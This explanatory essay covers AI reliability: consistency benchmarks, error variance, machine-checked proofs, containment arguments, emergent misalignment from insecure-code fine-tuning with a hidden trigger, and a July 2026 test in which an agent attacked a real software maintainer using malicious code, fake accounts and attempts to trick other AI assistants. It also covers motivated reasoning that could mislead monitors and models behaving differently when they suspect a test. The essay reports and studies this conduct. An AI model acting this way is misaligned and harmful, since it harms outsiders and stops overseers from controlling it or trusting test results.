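Some of those later models took a different test in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to calculate how often it would be right in a single attempt, in four attempts at one question, and in all sixteen attempts across a family.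 The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | Right in one attempt | Right in all four attempts at a question | Right in all sixteen attempts across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
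| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly 97.8% of the time. If its errors had been independent of one another, it would have had only about a 70% chance of sixteen correct answers in a row. The actual figure was 92.4%, because it tended to fail the same few questions every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was much more erratic. It answered 83.6% of questions correctly at least once in four attempts, but only 52.6% correctly all four times.

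These results are more encouraging than the Princeton ones. The most accurate model was also the most consistent, and both OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models improved a good deal from one version to the next. But the models answered single questions without tools, so small errors had less chance to build up than they would in a long task. Consistency also depended on how much reasoning the model was set to do. GPT-6.2 Astra's score for sixteen attempts fell to 74.3% at the lowest reasoning setting.

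The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores probably understate how well models do on everyday questions. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so most of the questions were not chosen for those models' weaknesses.

### Whether people can foresee the errors

People who use a model also form expectations about it, often from a few examples. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied these expectations in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, because people draw the wrong conclusions from what they have seen a model do.

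In another 2024 study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou and others found that newer models often gave a plausible wrong answer where older ones had avoided the question, and that people checking the answers often missed the errors. Both studies used models that are now old, as did the test in which people predicted where GPT-4 would succeed and barely beat guessing.

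Kelly and colleagues compared which questions were hard for people and for models, though they did not ask anyone to predict a model's errors. Four people tried each of 315 original questions without tools. They did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions, with 76% correct, and best on questions about pictures, with 84%. The models did best on the mathematical and rule-following questions, with 98%, and worst on the pictures, with 83%. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so someone who expected a model to do badly in the same categories as a person would have been wrong more often than right.

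Earlier research had suggested the opposite, that models tend to fail more on questions people find difficult. The choice of questions may explain some of the difference. A set of questions that people find easy but a model has answered incorrectly will contain many cases where difficulty for people doesn't match difficulty for the model.

Results from other models would have been a better guide to a model's failures. In one family of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which accounted for 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three combined. A company that had tested several rival models could have predicted this failure in its own. Testing its own model on a similar question would have helped less, because a model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others.

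### Systematic and random errors

GPT-6.2 Astra's repeated failures are systematic errors, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's changing answers contain more random ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two kinds with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the average result and the right one, and variance is the spread of results around their average. Suppose an airline's agent should refund $100. If it always refunds $120, its bias is 20 and its variance is 0, so its mean squared error is 400. If it refunds $80 half the time and $120 the other half, its average is right, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 400 and its mean squared error is the same.

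One test would reveal the first agent's fault, and the airline could correct it by subtracting $20. A hundred tests of the second agent would show how likely each amount is, but not which customer will be underpaid next. The predictable fault may still cost the airline more, because it adds $20 to every refund until somebody notices, while the random errors roughly balance out over many customers.

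Hägele and colleagues measured the share of error that comes from variance, which they call "error incoherence". It is 0 for the first refund agent and 1 for the second. They tested 2025 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science, general knowledge, programming and safety, generally collecting at least 30 responses to each question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors.

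Harder questions take longer, so the researchers tested whether difficulty alone explained this pattern by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had a larger random share, even though their accuracy was about the same. When an agent takes unusually long, its supervisor therefore learns little about whether it will fail, but has reason to expect that any failure will be hard to reproduce.

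*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests instead that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look justified, in which case the pattern would come from the questions rather than the models. The experiment does not rule this out, but the pattern could still help people forecast errors whatever its cause.

Larger versions of Qwen3, a Chinese model family, made errors that were less random on easy questions but more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers divides the variance by their number, so the average of four answers has a quarter of the variance of one. This works for a multiple-choice test, but not for actions an agent can't undo, such as sending an email.

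The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the random share of a model's errors does not measure how large those errors are. A nearly perfect model whose few remaining errors are random would count as highly "incoherent", though it might be very capable of pursuing a goal. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that the measure concerns what a model does when it fails, and that bad behaviour is less dangerous if it does not persist from one run to the next.

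The critic is right that nobody should read the measure as a sign of how competently a system can pursue a goal. The researchers conceded that their wording had caused confusion and revised their summary of the study. The new summary describes the link between long tasks and random errors as Hägele and colleagues' most robust finding, and the effect of size as inconsistent.

### Whether better models make reliability tests redundant

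Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers should not simply make models more capable and leave reliability to follow. They accept that an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim complete confidence every time. But they say that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder tasks as models improve. Until agents are perfect, two agents with the same accuracy can still need different treatment, because a developer can block only the failures that recur.

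*Humanity's First Exam* supports the objection more than the Princeton team's own results do. Its models ranked in almost the same order by single attempts as by sixteen, so accuracy on simple questions was a good guide to consistency. But an agent needs extremely high accuracy before its remaining failures stop mattering. If it succeeds 99% of the time, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 independent tasks without a failure. At 99.9%, the chance is 90%, which may be good enough for sorting a company's invoices but not for issuing its payments unchecked.

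## Chess programs and machine-checked proofs: trusting results without foreseeing the steps

Chess programs are the best-known example of machines that people can rely on without being able to predict what they will do. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, its programmers did not know which moves it would make. *Vinge's Principle*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI, explains that anyone who could predict every move could play just as well by copying them. Yampolskiy later used the same argument in his proof. But as a chess program gets stronger, its programmers become more confident that it will win.

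The principle takes its name from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that the world would pass beyond human understanding once it contained minds greater than ours. *Vingean uncertainty*, which quotes his account, holds that people can know something about such minds.

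The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an everyday example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A friend drives him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. He needs to know only that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

Yudkowsky also imagines an amateur watching Kasparov play a weaker grandmaster. The amateur can only guess at the best move in each position, and would make the same guess for either player. The amateur's belief that Kasparov is better changes only the forecast of who will win.

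*Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary program called RandomBlue to distinguish forecasting a program's next move from forecasting whether it will win. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer gives each a 5% chance, RandomBlue picks one at random with those same probabilities. The observer's forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both programs, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a very surprising move, it has probably found something the observer missed, while a very surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

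Forecasts like these depend on knowing what the player is trying to achieve. Deep Blue's programmers wrote the aim of winning into the program, whereas the developers of a trained model have to infer its aims from tests. The aim must also cover everything people care about. Winning is a sufficient aim in chess because no legal sequence of moves hurts anyone, but a friend whose only aim is to drive to the airport could endanger people by running every red light and still achieve it.

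### Yampolskiy's opposite conclusion

Yampolskiy accepts that people can often predict what result a superhuman system will reach, but uses Vinge's principle to argue that this is not enough. He points out that a system can reach any desirable result in endlessly many ways, and holds that most of them have harmful side effects. Someone who can predict only the result cannot rule out those harms. He concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, though safer AI is achievable. In *On Controllability of AI* he adds that partial safety is worthless when a system could end humanity, so the problem of controlling such a system has no solution.

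Being able to predict an action doesn't make it safe, though his point about routes is sound. *On Controllability of AI* itself describes how several self-driving cars might respond to a passenger who says "Please stop the car!" One obeys literally and stops in the middle of the highway, while another waits until it can pull over safely. The passenger can predict exactly what the literal car will do, but is in more danger there than in the car that chooses its own stopping place.

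People also don't need to predict a system's steps if they can inspect the result before it takes effect. Mathematicians did this in November 2026 with a proof that none of them had read.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. The function's inputs are complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and its zeros are the inputs at which it equals 0. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the proof's files, gives the hypothesis as the statement that every zero other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part ½.

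Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 after months of work with the company's AI model, Claude. He guided the approach, but Claude supplied much of the technical argument, including parts in areas he had not mastered. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge instead released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

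The mathematician Thomas Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People used to write such proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

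Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. The check is the same whether a step is routine or brilliant, and whether a person or an AI wrote it. Checking a proof is also much quicker than finding it. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that an independent program called nanoda checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

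In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), posted on the blog Xena eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The day after the release, the communities of Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, answered yes to all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Question | How the communities answered it |
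|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the mathematical one? | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it |

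If trust means depending on a system without checking each action, these mathematicians did not trust Claude at all. They trusted the checkers.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel during 2026, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of proving a theorem. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an AI agent try this unless asked to. He responded to the bugs by building con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

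Using several checkers also helps. If three checkers each had a one in a thousand chance of passing a bad proof, and their faults were independent, all three would pass it with a chance of one in a billion. But a flaw in Lean's underlying logic could cause all of them to pass a bad proof, and con-leche's proof addresses that possibility.

In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports that Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's supervision. Claude therefore helped to write both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and one of the checkers that accepted it. The checking was not circular, because nanoda and the official kernel, which are older than con-leche, also checked the proof. De Moura acknowledges that con-leche's guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, and that a fault in the software used to build con-leche could undermine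 that guarantee.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the new version's five theorems are worded exactly as before and that six checkers accepted it. Because the wording was the same, nobody had to vet the statements again, even though Sernau's team had rewritten the proof.

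People took longer to understand the proof. By 22 November Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. A proof that people can read is not necessarily more reliable, though. Torres notes that on the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by a human author, and that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

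### What people still have to check

No checker can tell whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the result that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n of 3 or more. He gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but uses Lean's "natural numbers", which include 0. The statement is therefore false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

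That mistake would come to light, because nobody could prove the false statement. Making a statement too weak is more dangerous, since Lean may then accept a valid proof of less than people wanted. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proved the main theorem.

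People had to read very little for Alpöge's proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines that state all the theorems, including those that extend the hypothesis to a wider family of functions. Small details in these lines matter. For example, one of the wider statements covers zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1, and it would be false if it also allowed a real part of exactly 0, because some of the functions have zeros there.

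Other theorems require far more reading. The statement of one recent AI-written proof, on the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. He argues that the AI's success in proving the theorem from these definitions is the best evidence that they are right.

Identifiable people also had to take responsibility for the two proofs, whose steps no one had foreseen. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof in their own names. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with enough memory to compile it.

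### The limits on checking programs

A Lean proof is easy to check because its author has supplied every step. Working out what an arbitrary program will do is much harder, and for some questions no general method exists.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Then H could be used to build another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text. D runs forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of H's answer, so H is wrong about D. But H was assumed to be right in every case, so H cannot exist.

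Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this "halting problem" to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof as part of an argument that nobody can verify whether a general AI is aligned. For example, a perfect test for whether a program prints an insult for at least one input is impossible, because it would solve the halting problem. To find out whether some program X stops, one could apply the test to a new program that first runs X and then prints an insult, since the new program prints the insult only if X stops.

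In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the same reasoning to harm. They describe a program that runs another program in isolation and then runs a routine that harms people only if the isolated program stops. A perfect test for harm would therefore also solve the halting problem. They conclude that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, because it could run any program.

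This conclusion depends heavily on their definition of containment, which requires blocking every harmful run and allowing every harmless one. The theorem still allows a cautious operator to block any program that nobody has shown to be safe, though this will block some harmless programs too. Lean works in much the same way. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary mathematical statement has a proof, so whoever wants Lean to accept a statement has to find the proof.

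People can also settle particular cases without a general method. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with very simple imaginary computers that have five internal states. In 2016 there were about 40 of these that no one had proved would run forever. An online collaboration settled the last of them in 2024, with a proof checked in Coq, a system similar to Lean.

Engineers can also build programs that are easy to check. Yampolskiy agrees that people can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and con-leche is a more ambitious example. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) starts from Rice's theorem and concludes that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture rather than impose it on a finished model. It also calls for a guarantee that the system will always stop. That would avoid the halting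 problem but would not prevent harm, since an agent can do damage in its first few steps.

Alfonseca and colleagues have a better objection that does not depend on their theorem. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as train schedulers, but argue that a superintelligence would take the state of the whole world as its input. The guarantee for con-leche covers one program with a precisely defined job. To prove that an agent with an email account will harm nobody, its developers would need a formal definition of harm and a model of everyone who might read its emails.

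### When checking can replace prediction

People can rely on checking instead of prediction when they can specify success, the check is easier than the task, and they can hold the result back until it passes. Alpöge's proof met all three conditions.

A specification can fail by omitting a requirement. Suppose a company asks an AI to write a program that sorts a list of customers, and accepts any program whose output is in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. The company also has to require that the output contain the same customers as the input. Most people would think of that, but a fair redundancy plan or a tactful letter has many more requirements, and no one could write them all down.

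Chess meets the other two conditions but not the one about easier checking. An operator could hold back each of Deep Blue's moves for inspection, but only a stronger player could reliably tell whether a surprising move was a mistake. People who rely on a chess program therefore rely on a forecast based on its record, which is the kind of forecast the Predictable AI proposal recommends.

An unreliable system can be useful if its bad results can be held back. An AI that finds a valid proof in 1% of attempts has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 500 independent attempts, and the proof checker discards the failures. By contrast, an agent that sends emails without review will send about five bad ones in every 500 even if 99% are fine, and nobody can take them back once the recipients have read them.

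A company can get the same protection by having the agent save its emails as drafts. But a person then has to read every draft, which uses up some of the time the agent saved. The reader may also miss a problem, such as a promise another department cannot keep.

A perfect check of the result does not cover what the system did to produce it. The checkers showed that Claude's proof was valid, but they would have accepted the same file if Claude had broken into another company's computers while working on it. This is Yampolskiy's point about harmful routes, and it applies to any agent that can act on the outside world before it delivers its result. To rely on checking alone, an operator would also have to hold back those actions until they had been checked.

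## A training experiment and a safety test that surprised developers

Nobody can specify good conduct precisely enough for a program like Lean's kernel to check it, so developers train a model toward the conduct they want, test a sample of its behaviour, and infer from the sample how it will act in use. That inference failed in a training experiment in 2025 and again in a British government safety test in July 2026.

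### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the experiment in *Emergent Misalignment*, released in February 2025 and later published in revised form in *Nature*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of about 6,000 new examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

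The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked for its philosophical views on humans and AI, for example, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a set of questions the team had selected were harmful, while the original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to them. In the *Nature* version of the paper, the rate reached 50% for some models.

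*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, describes two control conditions. Models that Betley's team trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code when the examples presented it as educational, as if for a class on computer security. The flaws in the code alone therefore cannot explain the effect. A developer who inspected only the code could not have told the harmful training set from the harmless one.

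Betley's team also trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request. The model then gave harmful answers to other questions only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. They knew the field well, so carelessness does not explain their surprise.

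### What the explanation made foreseeable

Within months, researchers at OpenAI offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into "features", patterns that respond to particular kinds of content. One feature became more active after the bad training. In ordinary text it responded most strongly to the words of morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model give harmful answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model give fewer of them.

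On this account, a model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character. Someone who secretly gives a customer dangerous code is probably malicious in other ways, so training on such code makes the model more likely to imitate malicious characters. The explanation fits the educational control, because a teacher who shows flawed code to a class isn't acting maliciously.

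Now that the surprising result has been published and explained, it is a known kind of failure. A company that fine-tunes a model can ask it questions on unrelated subjects before release. The test can be short, because if each answer has a 20% chance of being harmful, ten answers have an 89% chance of including at least one harmful one. The company can also monitor the persona feature, and OpenAI's researchers found that a few hundred good examples were enough to repair a misaligned model. A developer who skipped these steps in 2026 could not easily call the result unforeseeable, though this doesn't settle how much weight a court would give to published knowledge.

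A developer can know about this kind of failure without knowing which training set will cause it. A company could screen its training data for harmful content, but the educational control suggests that the effect also depends on context. A set of examples might therefore pass the screen and still make the model misaligned, so the company would also have to test the model after training.

### The July 2026 safety test

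The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests how well new models can attack computer networks. In one exercise, an AI agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI ran this exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet.

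Almost all of this conduct came from one model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports it in 9 of the model's 43 runs, or 21%. That leaves one such run among the other 79. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

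AISI later acknowledged that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had also not told the models to stay off the internet. A tester who gives an agent hacking tasks and an open connection can foresee that it may attack something outside the exercise, even though nobody could have predicted that the maintainer would be affected.

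AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, when data left a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had already acted before anyone noticed. AISI has since stopped giving agents internet access by default in its cyber tests.

### Replaying the attack

During the worst run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. AISI's study of the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested whether this was an honest mistake. If it was, clear evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped the attack.

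An agent on a long task periodically condenses its work so far into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. From each edited summary they did one of two things:

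- They let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, while another AI system without internet access made up realistic results for its actions.
- They asked the model directly about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But the clarifications made no difference when it continued the task, and even with all 16, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs.

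The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, but it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. This direct ban worked far better than information about the victim, though with so few runs the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Operators usually put such bans in their instructions to the model, where they might work better than in a summary.

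These replays began when the model was about to attack, so they measured how readily it would abandon a plan, not how often it would form one. The 100% rate in the replays and the 21% rate in the original test therefore measure different things.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they answered that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

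A tester who had relied on an interview with Mythos 5 would have heard the right moral judgment but wrongly predicted how the model would behave. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training, the part of training meant to make it act as intended, may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not test this because they lacked details of the training. If they are right, good answers in training are evidence of good conduct mainly in situations that resemble the training. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) acknowledges that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that agents will always behave as intended.

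### Reasons that favoured the attack

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. In 90% of its answers it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 17% it argued that a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. That argument assumes the attack was part of the exercise.

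Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", since that conclusion let the model carry on with its task. Some of this one-sidedness is expected, because the maintainer was real and most arguments for that would be sound. Two other findings are better evidence of motivated reasoning. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so a general lack of ability does not explain them. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it got further into the task, although it had found no new evidence.

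This makes supervision harder. Companies often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its reasoning, and the monitor may accept a confident explanation of why the target is fictional. Anthropic studied a similar incident and concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed it for this reason. In many other runs, a monitor would have had even less evidence of a problem. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the replays in which the attack continued.

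### Testing other models and other scenarios

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, the researchers built 100 simulated scenarios. In each, an agent had already failed to break into a legitimate target by several routes. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
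|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

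GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. It held back mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might attack where that is easier, and a more capable successor might attack too. Opus 4.8's score may be too low, because most of its runs reached the limit on how much text it could process before finishing.

Mythos 5's 60% result shows that a sealed test could have revealed the problem without involving a stranger. Anthropic or AISI could have built such a test before July, but they would have had to think of it first, and the researchers who built it already knew what to look for. After the incident, testers of any similar agent can no longer say they didn't know about the problem. OpenAI's agents also attacked the AI-sharing site Hugging Face that July, and Meta and Google later reported their own incidents.

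Alignment tests are also harder to design than tests of skill. AISI explains that skill tests measure what a model can do, while alignment tests measure whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity. A model can demonstrate a skill by using it once, but no number of well-behaved runs proves that it would never misbehave.

### When a model suspects a test

Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5 in the scenarios, but they were also much more likely to identify the scenarios as possible alignment tests. Mythos 5 did so in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

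Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. It makes test results a weaker guide to how the model will act when nobody is testing it. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI systems for deception, warns that a model capable of deception could look harmless in tests and behave differently afterwards. Predictions can fail even if the model is not scheming. Drivers slow down near police cars without any secret plan, and speeds measured only there would underestimate how fast they usually drive.

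Experiments support the concern. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that a model engaged in covert harmful behaviour more often when researchers removed its awareness of being tested, and less often when they added it. This awareness was therefore causing some of the model's good behaviour.

A test can also overstate how often a model would attack in real use. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated, but not that anyone is judging its conduct, may attack more freely because it sees no victim. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of its runs, so its 32% attack rate might be higher than it would be on the real internet. But models can suspect a simulation in real use too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that this suspicion appeared in a model's reasoning in 0.76% of its real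 traffic inside the company. They conclude that testers should take misconduct seriously even when a model's reasoning calls the setting a simulation, since Mythos 5's reasoning also called its setting a simulation while it was attacking a real person.

A high rate of suspicion is easy to overinterpret, because a model can consider a possibility without accepting it. The rate also does not show that suspicion changed what the model did, or that the model would behave worse in ordinary use. If the model were just as suspicious while doing real work, its good behaviour might carry over.

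Frequent suspicion of being tested reduces how much a tester can learn from good results. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs of a test. The tester could say with 95% confidence that its rate of misconduct is below about 0.3%. If the model voiced suspicion in 960 of the runs and the tester counts only the other 40, that limit rises to about 7%. With so few runs, the tester can no longer rule out a rate near 7%, but has no evidence that the model misbehaves that often.

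Even in those 40 runs, the model may have suspected it was being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that AISI found an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. Testers who count only what a model writes down can therefore underestimate how often it recognizes a test.

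### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A small test can also mislead because a model that behaves well in 1,000 trials may still do something dangerous when customers send it millions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate this risk before release.

The same request can produce different answers, so the researchers estimate the probability that it will produce a bad one, rather than recording whether it did so once. They call this the request's elicitation probability. A request that has never produced a bad answer may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so. The few requests with the highest probabilities account for much of the risk, so the researchers study how the highest probability rises as the number of requests increases.

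Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the worst one in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst one in a thousand has 10⁻³. With ten times as many requests, the exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, or to three quarters of its previous size. The method assumes that this pattern continues:

| Number of requests | Exponent | Highest expected probability of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
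| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |

Only the first two rows come from the test, and the rest are forecasts. Jones and colleagues fit their line to the ten worst results rather than to two points. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests that score above ψ is roughly a straight line, aψ + b. They base this approximation on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

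Small risks can also add up over many requests, just as an agent's small error rate adds up over a long series of tasks. If each of 10,000 requests has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

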